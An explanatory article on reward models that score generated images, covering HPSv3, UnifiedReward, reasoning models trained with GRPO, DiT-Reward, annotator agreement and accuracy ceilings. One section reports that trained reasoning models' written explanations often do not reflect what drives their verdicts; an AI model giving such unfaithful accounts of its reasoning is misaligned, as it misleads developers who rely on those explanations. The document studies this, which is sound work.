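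Collins and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. They used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how satisfying it was as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide. One model learned the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right actions, and then combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted the ratings better at every amount of training data reported, and at a lower estimated cost. When people compared images selected by the two kinds of model, they chose the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the attribute-based model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

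This test is not decisive, because AI models supplied the attribute labels and some of those labels may have been wrong. A weighted sum may also be too simple. If a melted paw ruins an otherwise good image but hardly matters in a bad one, no fixed weight for defects can represent both cases.

The attributes may also have been the wrong ones, since nobody knows every attribute that shapes real preferences. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues invented a rule that rated images by whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned these three attributes predicted the rule's ratings better than one that learned only the final rating. Adding more attributes helped little, and using only unrelated ones made the predictions much worse.

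Asking about more attributes also takes time and can produce little information. Raters took about as long to compare distortion (56 seconds) as overall preference (53 seconds). Each of the other attributes took between 13 and 24 seconds. Raters were unsure which image was more distorted in 31% of cases, which was more captivating in 63%, and which was more chaotic in 74%.

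## What changes when a vision-language model does the scoring?

VisionReward uses a vision-language model only to answer yes/no questions about an image. Other methods have the model make the overall judgment, in one of three ways. HPSv3 replaces the model's text output with a layer that returns a number. UnifiedReward keeps the text output and trains the model to write a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Many researchers show two images to a general model such as GPT-4o and ask which is better, without training it for the task.

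Reward models built on vision-language models avoid some limits of CLIP-type reward models. A vision-language model processes the prompt and the image together and accepts prompts far longer than CLIP's 77-token limit. It also usually works with larger images. HPSv3 shrinks images to fit 448 × 448 pixels, which keeps about 19% of the pixels of a 1024 × 1024 image, compared with about 5% for PickScore.

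### A number instead of text

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model processes one image with its prompt, and a small output network turns the features into a score. The researchers trained all the parameters on 1.5 million preference pairs from HPDv3 and older datasets. They used 48 graphics cards, compared with eight for PickScore.

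HPSv3 also treats the score differently. The output network returns two numbers for each image, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the score r is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with that mean and spread. The predicted chance that a person prefers image 1 is

P = ∫∫ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) · N(r₁ | μ₁, σ₁) · N(r₂ | μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

where sigmoid is the logistic function and N is the Gaussian density. This takes the Bradley-Terry probability for every possible pair of scores and averages them, giving likelier scores more weight.

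Suppose the scientist panda has a mean of 10 and the flawless panda a mean of 8. The prediction then depends on the spread, which is the same for both images in this example:

| Standard deviation of each score | Chance that the scientist wins | Penalty if the person chose the scientist | Penalty if the person chose the other panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.69 |
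| 3 | 67% | 0.40 | 1.10 |

With a standard deviation of 3, the flawless panda has the higher score in nearly a third of the possible cases, which moves the prediction towards 50%. A wide spread lowers the training loss when the prediction is wrong and raises it when the prediction is right. Training therefore pushes the model towards wide spreads for images on which people's choices are hard to predict. The image with the higher mean is always the predicted winner, whatever the spread, because the formula gives it a probability above 50%. The spread can therefore improve pairwise accuracy only by changing what the model learns during training.

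Ma and colleagues tested the choice of network and loss separately. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent on four test sets:

| Starting network | Loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | not stated | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | with spread | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | without spread | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
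| Qwen2-VL-7B | with spread | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

A vision-language model isn't automatically better than CLIP, since the 2-billion-parameter version did worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets. The new loss added 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and less than a point on the other test sets. A larger gain on Pick-a-Pic would make sense, because each choice in it comes from a single user, while HPDv3's filter had already removed most pairs on which annotators disagreed. But HPSv3's reported 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic is in doubt, because Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, ran the released model under the official Pick-a-Pic rules and measured 65.1%.

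The 13-point lead of Qwen2-VL-7B over CLIP-H on HPDv3 may also overstate the effect of the network. HPS v2, a CLIP-H model that never trained on HPDv3, scored 65.3% there, more than the CLIP-H in this comparison. The comparison used the same training settings for every network, and these may have suited CLIP badly. Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3's design on older datasets, and the larger network improved accuracy little without the newer and larger training set. Trained only on HPD v2, it scored 82.3% on that dataset's test and 66.6% on HPDv3, compared with 83.3% and 65.3% for HPS v2. Trained only on Pick-a-Pic, it scored 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 70.5% for PickScore.

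Ma and colleagues also used HPSv3 to select images over several rounds. Four generators each make images for a prompt, and the generator whose images have the highest average score continues. The software then adds noise to that generator's best image, has the generator restore it, and repeats this with the best result. In a study with 100 images, people preferred the results with HPSv3 to those from the same procedure with ImageReward in 87% of comparisons.

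### Training a model to write its verdict

UnifiedReward gives its judgments as text. To build it, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained LLaVA-OneVision 7B on about 236,000 examples. For a pair of images, the target answer is a sentence stating which is better. For a single image, it is a rating on the original dataset's scale. Where a dataset includes people's reasons, the model learns to write those too. As with any language model, training raises the probability of each word in the target answer.

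Only about 69,000 of the examples concern generated images. The rest concern generated videos, or answers to questions about images and videos. Wang and colleagues tested whether these other tasks helped on GenAI-Bench, a set of human preferences unrelated to the compositional benchmark of the same name. Training only on generated images gave 64.0% accuracy on image pairs without ties. Repeating those examples to match the full training length gave 65.0%, and training on all the tasks gave 70.9%. Varied new examples therefore helped more than repetition, but the test didn't compare the other tasks with the same number of new image preferences. The starting model mattered about as much. The same training reached 76.0% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 79.0% with the 32-billion-parameter version.

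A model that can both compare and rate images is useful for choosing training pairs for an image generator. UnifiedReward first compares ten images in five pairs, which gives five winners and five losers. It then rates all ten, and the highest-rated winner and lowest-rated loser become a training pair. A generator fine-tuned on pairs chosen this way scored higher on PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward than one fine-tuned on pairs from either step alone, but no people judged the images.

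### Reasoning before the verdict

People's written reasons are scarce, so developers who want a model to reason at length usually have it learn from its own attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, turned UnifiedReward into a reasoning model, UnifiedReward-Think, in three stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step comparisons for a small set of image pairs. The researchers kept those that ended in the right verdict and trained the model to imitate them.
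2. The model wrote its own comparisons for a much larger set, which also covered video and question answering. It trained again on the ones with correct verdicts.
3. The pairs it had got wrong went into reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a reward. Here, an answer gets one point for the right format and one for the right verdict. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If six of ten well-formatted answers are correct, the average reward is 1.6, and the adjusted values are +0.82 for the correct answers and −1.22 for the wrong ones. If all ten are correct, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so it makes sense to save the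 difficult pairs for this stage.

Wang and colleagues report that reasoning improved accuracy, and that the trained model also gave better verdicts when it answered without reasoning first. All three stages check only the final verdict. With two images, a random guess is right half the time, so bad reasoning often receives the full reward.

In *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards*, Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to reason about an image and then write a rating. They found that accuracy also depends a lot on how one reads the score from the text. Using only the written rating loses information. Suppose the model gives one image a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 4.1.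 Using the expected rating raised accuracy on ImageReward's test set from 59.2% to 64.9%, about the same as the original ImageReward model, which does no reasoning.

### Does the reasoning matter?

A second paper from the same group, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, tried to make the reasoning support the verdict. They gave the reasoning, without its final answer, to a "listener", a copy of the original model that doesn't change during training. The listener then estimates the probability that the correct image is better. The reward is

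r = r_fmt + 0.5 · r_acc + 0.5 · max(0, p − 0.5)

where r_fmt is 1 for the right format, r_acc is 1 for the right verdict, and p is the listener's probability for the correct image. A correct answer whose reasoning brings the listener to 90% gets 1.7. One that leaves the listener at 50% or below gets 1.5. The listener can add at most 0.25, half as much as a correct verdict.

Reasoning and the listener made almost no difference on ImageReward's test set. Fine-tuning without reasoning reached 66.9% accuracy, GRPO with reasoning 67.2%, and GRPO with the listener 67.4%. With about 6,400 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about a point. The differences were larger on pairs from newer generators, including Flux and DALL·E 3. On the pairs where people agreed most, the reasoning model trained without the listener reached 72% and the one trained with it 76%.

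The researchers then replaced each model's reasoning with the fixed sentence "I have finished thinking." The ordinary reasoning model did just as well without its reasoning (73%), so the reasoning apparently had little influence on its verdicts. Accuracy fell from 76% to 70% for the model trained with the listener, which suggests that it did use its reasoning. Even so, another language model classified 8.3% of its answers as contradicting the reasoning before them, compared with 10.1% for the ordinary version. A developer who wants to know why an image lost therefore can't assume that these explanations give the real reason.

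The same experiments showed a weakness of fixed rating scales. A model trained to rate ImageReward's older images gave the top rating to most images from newer generators, so its ratings barely separated them. Training on pairs of images worked better. To score many images, the researchers picked one at random as an anchor, gave it a score of 0.5, and scored each of the others by its predicted chance of beating the anchor. This takes only one comparison per image, but if the anchor is very bad, nearly every image beats it and the scores crowd together near 1.

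### Asking a general model

A general vision-language model needs only instructions to score images, not preference data. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash one image at a time and asked for ratings from 1 to 10 on prompt alignment, visual quality, realism and detail, followed by an overall rating and a one-sentence reason. Changing this list of criteria, called a rubric, takes minutes, whereas changing a trained reward model's criteria requires new data. These ratings work reasonably well for comparing generators, because averaging over 2,048 prompts can reveal differences smaller than one point. They are less useful for choosing between two good images that both get an 8.

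General models do much better when they compare two outputs directly than when they rate each one separately. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a benchmark covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 69% with direct comparison and 51% with separate ratings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 72% and 53%. Many of the errors with separate ratings may be ties.

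Each comparison in the benchmark has a free-form criterion, written by one of three doctoral students, and a label marking which output meets it better. In one example, the outputs are portraits of an owl-like character and the criterion is that the face should have a clear axis of symmetry. GPT-4o wrote that both faces were symmetrical and chose the more traditional one, while the annotators chose the other.

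The text-to-image part has 509 such comparisons. On those without ties, HPS v2 was right 73.7% of the time, more than any of the general models, which included InternVL3-14B (72.8%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8%) and GPT-4o (69.6%). This is surprising because HPS v2 was never trained to follow criteria, but a model that scores general appeal could do well here if the better-looking image usually meets the criterion too. With so few comparisons, the lead over GPT-4o is close to the margin of error, and some of the images came from HPD v2, the dataset HPS v2 was trained on.

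Jin and colleagues tested how well models apply a criterion that conflicts with their own preferences. They first asked each model for its preference without a criterion, then compared its accuracy on cases where the criterion led to the same choice and cases where it led to the opposite one. Accuracy was 26 points lower in the conflicting cases for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rubric therefore doesn't remove the influence of a model's own preferences, though these models were from 2024 and newer ones may follow criteria better.

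Across the benchmark, having general models write a critique before the verdict helped the weaker ones, but made little difference to the stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse.

When a model compares two images, its judgment can also depend on their order, as *PosterReward* warns. HPSv3 doesn't have this problem because it scores images one at a time. Suppose a model gives the scientist panda a 70% chance of being better when that image comes first, and 45% when it comes second. Swapping the order would then reverse the verdict. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 57.5%, but takes twice the computation.

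### Models that choose their own criteria

Some newer reward models generate their own criteria for comparing images. *DyCoRM* first trains a model based on InternVL-3-8B to write criteria for a prompt and two images, such as readable text for a poster or facial expression for a story illustration. It then trains the model to compare the images on one criterion, several, or overall. For each pair in the training data, one annotator proposed five criteria, and others revised the list until three in a row wanted no further changes.

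The design is promising, but the reported results are hard to trust. The paper reports that InternVL3.5-8B has an accuracy of 0.519 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 on ImageReward's test set. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it should be close to zero when a model choosing between two images has that accuracy. For every general model, the reported kappa is exactly 0.03 below the accuracy.

*Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes UnifiedReward-Flex, which also adapts its criteria to the prompt and the image. It learns first by imitating another model's reasoning and then from preferences between alternative pieces of reasoning.

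Training on written criteria may matter less for images than one might expect. Jin and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on 317,000 pairs, 69,000 of which came with a criterion written by GPT-4o. Leaving out those 69,000 pairs lowered the model's overall accuracy from 73.7% to 65.9% but slightly raised its accuracy on text-to-image comparisons, from 67.1% to 68.0%.

### Scoring with an image generator

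DiT-Reward takes its features from an image generator instead of a vision-language model. A generator has to represent both the prompt and the image to produce a good picture, and Yang and colleagues tested whether those representations also predict preferences. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion parameters. Like many generators, it learns to remove noise from latents, which are compressed versions of images.

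To score an image, DiT-Reward converts it to a latent z₀ and adds a very small amount of random noise ε:

z = 0.995 · z₀ + 0.005 · ε

The noise makes the input more like what the generator learned from, without visibly changing the image. The generator processes the latent together with the prompt. DiT-Reward averages the image features at four of the generator's 38 layers, and a small output network turns them into a score. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the same data sources as HPSv3.

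DiT-Reward scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than HPSv3 on all four test sets. With only the output network trained and the image generator unchanged, the model still reached 72.3% on HPDv3, so an ordinary image generator already represents much of what people prefer. The generator's middle layers were the most useful. When layers were tested individually, the first scored 58.7% and the 25th scored 72.0%.

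DiT-Reward and HPSv3 seem to have different strengths. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with each, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated the images from the DiT-Reward version as more realistic and detailed. The HPSv3 version followed prompts slightly more faithfully later in training. The researchers suggest that a generator's features represent structure better, while a vision-language model is better at following text.

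### What the extra size costs

The table shows reported times for one judgment. Yang and colleagues measured the first three on the same graphics card with 512 × 512 images. The UnifiedReward figures are approximate and come from a different setup.

| Scorer | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward, from the generator's latents | 54 ms | 16.1 GB |
| HPSv3 | 89 ms | 16.0 GB |
| DiT-Reward, from a finished image | 154 ms | 27.2 GB |
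| UnifiedReward, direct answer | about 1 s | not reported |
| UnifiedReward, with brief reasons | about 3 s | not reported |

DiT-Reward is faster than HPSv3 only when the images come from a generator that uses the same latents, because it can then skip the conversion to pixels and back. Neither comparison includes a CLIP-based model. As a rough estimate, PickScore should need less than a tenth of HPSv3's computation per image, because its CLIP-H model has about 1 billion parameters and processes a quarter as many pixels.

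The number of comparisons also affects how long best-of-n selection takes. HPSv3 takes about 9 seconds to score 100 images one after another. A model that takes 3 seconds to compare a pair needs about 5 minutes to compare each image with a single anchor image, and over 4 hours to compare all 4,950 pairs.

Fine-tuning needs far more judgments. Yang and colleagues used 384 images per training step for at least 1,080 steps, or about 415,000 images. Scoring them one at a time on a single card would take about 6 hours with DiT-Reward, 10 hours with HPSv3, and two weeks at 3 seconds per image.

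## How often do people agree on which image is better?

In most studies, two people who compare the same pair of generated images choose the same one about 65% to 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rate depends heavily on the images. Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be, because no single prediction can match everyone. An accuracy of 65% may therefore be mediocre on one test and close to the best possible on another.

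### Measured agreement

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. The researchers may have agreed more often because they wrote the guidelines, but the difference could also be due to chance, since their figure has a reported spread of ±11.1 points. The annotators may also have agreed more often than the general public would, because Xu and colleagues had rejected applicants who agreed too little with others.

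In the test set of HPD v2, where ten labellers ranked the same images, two labellers agreed on 78.1% of pairs. Wu and colleagues also broke agreement down by the source of the images:

| Images compared | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
| DALL·E 2 and LAFITE | 86.4% |
| DALL·E 2 and MS-COCO photographs | 67.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 65.2% |
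| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |

People agree more often when one generator is much weaker than the other than when the two are about equally good. This probably explains most of the difference in agreement between HPD v2 and ImageReward. In HPD v2, agreement averages 65.1% for comparisons among just CogView2, DALL·E 2 and the two versions of Stable Diffusion. That is almost the same as in ImageReward, whose images all came from Stable Diffusion.

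For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPD v2. Convergence can't be the rate at which two people agree, because that rate is 78.1% in HPD v2, so the two convergence figures can be compared with each other but not with agreement rates from other papers. Ma and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of better annotation. More of HPDv3's pairs have an obvious winner, which may also explain the difference.

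In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images from differently fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When two annotators both had a preference, they chose the same image 83.8% of the time. Many of the prompts asked for things that are easy to check, such as a specific number of objects or a written word, so the choice often depended less on taste than in the other datasets.

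### Agreement beyond chance

The 83.8% figure excludes every pair that either annotator called a tie. If a tie counts as a third possible answer, agreement falls to between 72.0% and 78.8%, depending on which two annotators are compared. Judging by the published counts, one annotator declared 48 ties, another 27 and the third 7, so some of the disagreement is about when to call a tie.

Li and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

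κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, which averages 75.6% here with ties included. P_e is the agreement expected if everyone answered at random but gave each answer as often as the annotators did. To calculate it, one squares each answer's share and adds up the results. The annotators preferred the version trained with the new method in about 67% of their answers and the other version in 26%, and called a tie in 7%. This gives

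P_e = 0.67² + 0.26² + 0.07² ≈ 0.52, and κ = (0.756 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so the annotators were about halfway between the two. This sounds much worse than 83.8%, but both figures describe the same votes.

Kappa also depends on how researchers record the answers. Li and colleagues recorded which version won. One version won most of the time, so chance agreement was high. If they had recorded "first image" or "second image", with the order random but the same for all annotators, chance agreement would have been about 44% and kappa about 0.57. If annotators in ImageReward chose each position equally often and never declared ties, their 65.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.31.

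### How accurate can a reward model be?

Suppose a share m of people prefers the more popular image in a pair. Two people chosen at random agree if both choose the popular image or both choose the other one:

P(agree) = m² + (1 − m)² = 1 − 2m(1 − m)

A reward model makes the same prediction for everyone, so it is most accurate when it predicts the image most people prefer. A model that does this can predict a person's choice better than another person's preference does. For example, if 70% of people prefer image A, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, while a model that predicts A is right 70% of the time.

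The average agreement over many pairs doesn't determine how accurate the best possible model would be. An agreement of 65.3% could mean that people are unanimous on about 31% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best model would then be right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 65.3% overall. The same agreement would result if every pair divided people 77.7% to 22.3%, and the best model would then be right 77.7% of the time. These are the lowest and highest accuracies the best model could have at that level of agreement. For an average agreement a, the lowest is a and the highest is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

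| Judges | Average agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward annotators | 65.3% | 65.3% | 77.7% |
| ImageReward researchers | 71.2% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| HPD v2 labellers | 78.1% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| Annotators of Li and colleagues, without ties | 83.8% | 83.8% | 91.1% |

ImageReward's 65.1% accuracy on its own test set could therefore be almost at the ceiling or more than 12 points below it. The ceiling is probably above the bottom of the range, since HPSv3 reached 66.8% on the same test. The test choices may also be easier to predict than those on the 40 prompts, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more often than average.

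They also report that a single annotator matched the annotators' majority choice only 53.9% of the time, which conflicts with this reasoning. The figure should be at least 65.3%, because the chance that one annotator picks the majority choice, m, is never smaller than the chance that two annotators agree, 1 − 2m(1 − m). Counting ties as mismatches might explain the low figure, but it still can't be used as a ceiling on model accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeat it in their comparison of people and models.

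In HPD v2, which allows a more direct check, an individual labeller matched the averaged ranking of all ten 85.0% of the time, within the predicted range of 78.1% to 87.5%. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because each labeller's own ranking is part of the average. Even if ten people chose by tossing coins, each would match the majority about 62% of the time.

When the correct answer in a test is an average opinion instead of one person's choice, a perfect model could reach 100%, because it would only have to find the popular image. HPS v2's 83.3% accuracy on HPD v2 seems to have been measured this way, although it looks five points better than the 78.1% agreement between two people. Wu and colleagues also list the model's accuracy for each pair of generators. These figures average 83.3% and, apart from rounding, are all multiples of 0.25%, as one would expect with a single averaged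 label for each of the 400 prompts. The matching human figure is then 85.0%, so HPS v2 did slightly worse than one person at predicting the group's ranking.

### Did PickScore beat people?

Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore as "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts. Random guessing would score 56.8% on this test because the scoring gives half credit for some ties. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers.

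The annotators knew the prompt but not the user's idea for the image, and Kirstain and colleagues limit their claim to annotators in this position. PickScore had no access to the user's idea either, but it had learned from over half a million choices what users tend to like. As the ceiling calculation shows, a model can use these general preferences to outperform individual people without judging any image better than they do.

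The scoring rule also favoured the models. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user chose the first image, a 30% chance that they chose the second, and a 30% chance of a tie. Predicting the first image earns 0.55 points on average, while predicting a tie earns 0.65. A tie is the better prediction whenever both images have less than a 50% chance of being chosen. Kirstain and colleagues used validation data to set how close two scores had to be for each model to predict a tie. The experts could declare ties, but their judgements were not tuned in this way.

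The test had only 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The much smaller error reported for PickScore (0.142) covers only the variation between three training runs. PickScore's 2.5-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better even at this task.

### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

Researchers can raise agreement by discarding the pairs that divide people. Suppose half the pairs in a test split people 90% to 10%, and the other half split them 60% to 40%. Keeping only the first half changes the results as follows:

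| | All pairs | Only the 90–10 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two people | 67% | 82% |
| Accuracy of a model that always finds the popular image | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a model that finds it on the 90–10 pairs and guesses on the rest | 70% | 90% |

Both models look much better after filtering, although neither has changed. The filtered test also can't distinguish them, because it measures only whether a model recognizes clear winners.

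HPDv3's 95% confidence threshold is a filter of this kind. Eight of nine annotators agreed on its sample pair, which has a confidence of 0.98. A simple statistical test would explain that figure, because if nine people chose by coin toss, eight or more would pick a given image only 2% of the time. If Ma and colleagues calculated confidence this way, a pair judged by 19 annotators could pass with only 14 (74%) in agreement. But they also mention a 90% agreement threshold, which would exclude that pair and, strictly, the sample pair (89%) too, so it is unclear how many contested pairs remain in the training data.

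Xu and colleagues filtered by person, choosing test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. This probably removed some careless answers, but it may also have removed careful annotators with different tastes, so the test partly measures agreement with the researchers.

### Is disagreement noise or taste?

A 70–30 split can reflect a difference in taste, where 70% of people always prefer image A and the rest always prefer B, or noise, where everyone is unsure and picks A 70% of the time. In both cases, two people would agree 58% of the time, and an ordinary reward model could predict a person's choice correctly at most 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases they can't tell whether a disagreement in HPD v2 comes from taste or noise.

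Showing people the same pair twice would help separate taste from noise. In this example, they would repeat their choice every time if the split came from taste, but only 58% of the time if it came from noise. The agreement figures above all compare different people, so they can't be used to separate the two. Another way is to test whether knowing who is choosing improves predictions. A model given the person's identity could be right 100% of the time if the split came from taste, but still only 70% of the time if it came from noise.

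The researchers behind *Personalize at Test Time* tried this with Pick-a-Pic. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, and a neural network compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions. The researchers then trained an evaluator that scores an image x, made for the prompt c, on each dimension. These scores form a vector s(c, x), and the reward for user u is a weighted sum of them:

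r_u(c, x) = λ_u · s(c, x), where λ_u = G + b_u

G contains the average weights of all users, and b_u contains user u's deviations from them. Training fits the weights to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model and penalizes large deviations, so the weights for a user with little data stay close to the average.

The researchers tested the model on 50 held-out pairs from each of the 631 most active users. It predicted 77.1% of their choices, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in all four groups of users, including those with only 11 to 20 training pairs. At least some of the disagreement between users therefore seems to come from stable differences in taste.

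The 77.1% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the researchers held out pairs, not whole prompts. Since winning images in Pick-a-Pic appear in consecutive pairs, the same image can be in both the training and the test data. The version with shared weights could benefit from this overlap too, so the 7.6-point gain is more reliable than the accuracy.

The researchers simulated five users whose choices exactly followed a weighted sum of five known scores. After training on 100 choices, the method correctly predicted 89% to 91% of the others. The lower accuracy for real users could come from inconsistent choices or from preferences that the 50 dimensions don't capture.

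The personal rewards were also used to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user from ten of their past choices, then compared the personalized images with ordinary ones. It judged the personalized image a better match to the profile in 63.0% of comparisons, though the users themselves didn't judge the images. PickScore scored the personalized image higher only 47.6% of the time. A reward model trained on many people's choices may therefore miss an improvement that matters to one user.

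### When group preferences go in a circle

Differences in taste can also make it impossible to rank images for a group. Take the two pandas from the first example and add an image C, a boldly coloured panda with a lab coat, no flask and two malformed paws. Three people each care about a different quality:

| Person | Cares most about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Match to the prompt | A, C, B |
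| Ben | Freedom from defects | B, A, C |
| Chloe | Colour | C, B, A |

Each person ranks the images consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Two of the three people prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. Scores put the images in a single order, so they can't represent this cycle. Each image wins three of its six votes, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Any ranking without ties matches at most five of the nine votes (56%). A model that takes both images as input and predicts the winner directly could match six (67%), so the ceiling for a model that scores each image separately can be lower than m.

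Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, compare such preferences to rock-paper-scissors and argue that training shouldn't assume a single score. They treat fine-tuning as a game between two image generators, won by the one whose image people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither generator can win more often by changing what it produces. In the panda example, a generator that always produced A would lose two times out of three to one that always produced B. The equilibrium is to produce each image a third of the time, which wins half the comparisons against any opponent.

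In theory, each round of training changes the probability p(x) of an image x as follows:

p_new(x) ∝ exp(W(x)/η) · p_ref(x)^(τ/η) · p_old(x)^(1 − τ/η)

W(x) is the chance that people prefer x to an image from the current generator. The other two factors keep the new generator close to the original one (p_ref) and to the one from the previous round (p_old). The settings η and τ control the size of the change and the balance between these two factors.

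W(x) is hard to calculate because it requires comparing each image with many others. Hu and colleagues instead train on pairs of generated images with a logistic loss that favours the preferred one. Circular preferences can influence this training only if the labels contain them, which is impossible when a reward model labels the pairs by giving each image a single score. Hu and colleagues report better results than earlier preference-based methods, but their method also trains on new images from the generator, which could explain the improvement without circular preferences. It is still an open question how often circular preferences occur among real images. HPD v2's test set could help answer it, since ten people ranked the same images for each prompt.

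Scoring each image separately also ignores the other images shown with it. A designer looking for ideas gains little from four nearly identical images of pandas, even if each would score highly alone. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) therefore scores the whole set. It multiplies each image's relevance by one minus its similarity to the most similar image the user has already looked at. An image with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one adds only 0.08. In experiments with three sets of 500 prompts, accounting for variety brought the scores closer to people's preferences. The method needs at least one example image known to suit the prompt, so it is easier to use on benchmarks than on new requests from users.

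## How well do reward models predict judgments from other datasets?

Reward models usually best predict judgments from the dataset they were trained on. Developers hold out some of the pairs they collected for testing, so the test has the same kinds of prompts, generators and annotators as the training data. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 are between 65% and 77% accurate on their own held-out pairs, but between 54% and 60% accurate on a newer benchmark that none of them trained on.

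### Eight scorers on four test sets

Ma and colleagues compared HPSv3 with older models by listing the pairwise accuracy of eight scorers on four test sets. Chance accuracy is 50%, except on Pick-a-Pic, where half credit for ties raises it to 56.8%.

| Scorer | Training preferences | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION predictor | Ratings of single images | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
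| ImageReward | ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v1 | HPD v1 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| HPS v2 | HPD v2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | MHP | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | All four datasets, plus Midjourney choices | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

PickScore's accuracy is 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's test set and 61.6% on ImageReward's. Most of this 8.9-point drop comes from a difference in chance accuracy, since PickScore is 13.7 points above chance on Pick-a-Pic and 11.6 points above it on ImageReward. Comparing two models on the same test set avoids this problem. PickScore's accuracy is 9.4 points higher than the ImageReward model's on Pick-a-Pic but 3.5 points lower on ImageReward's test set.

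PickScore and HPS v2 are an even better comparison because they are nearly the same model with different training data. PickScore leads by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2 leads by 3.5 points on HPD v2. On HPDv3, which neither trained on, they are only 0.3 points apart. ImageReward's test set was also new to both, but HPS v2 leads there by 4.1 points, probably because ImageReward's data is similar to HPD v2. Both datasets use prompts from DiffusionDB and judgments from paid annotators, whose instructions usually put image quality above match to the prompt.

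Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3's design on one older dataset at a time, so that only the data differed:

| Training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPD v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |

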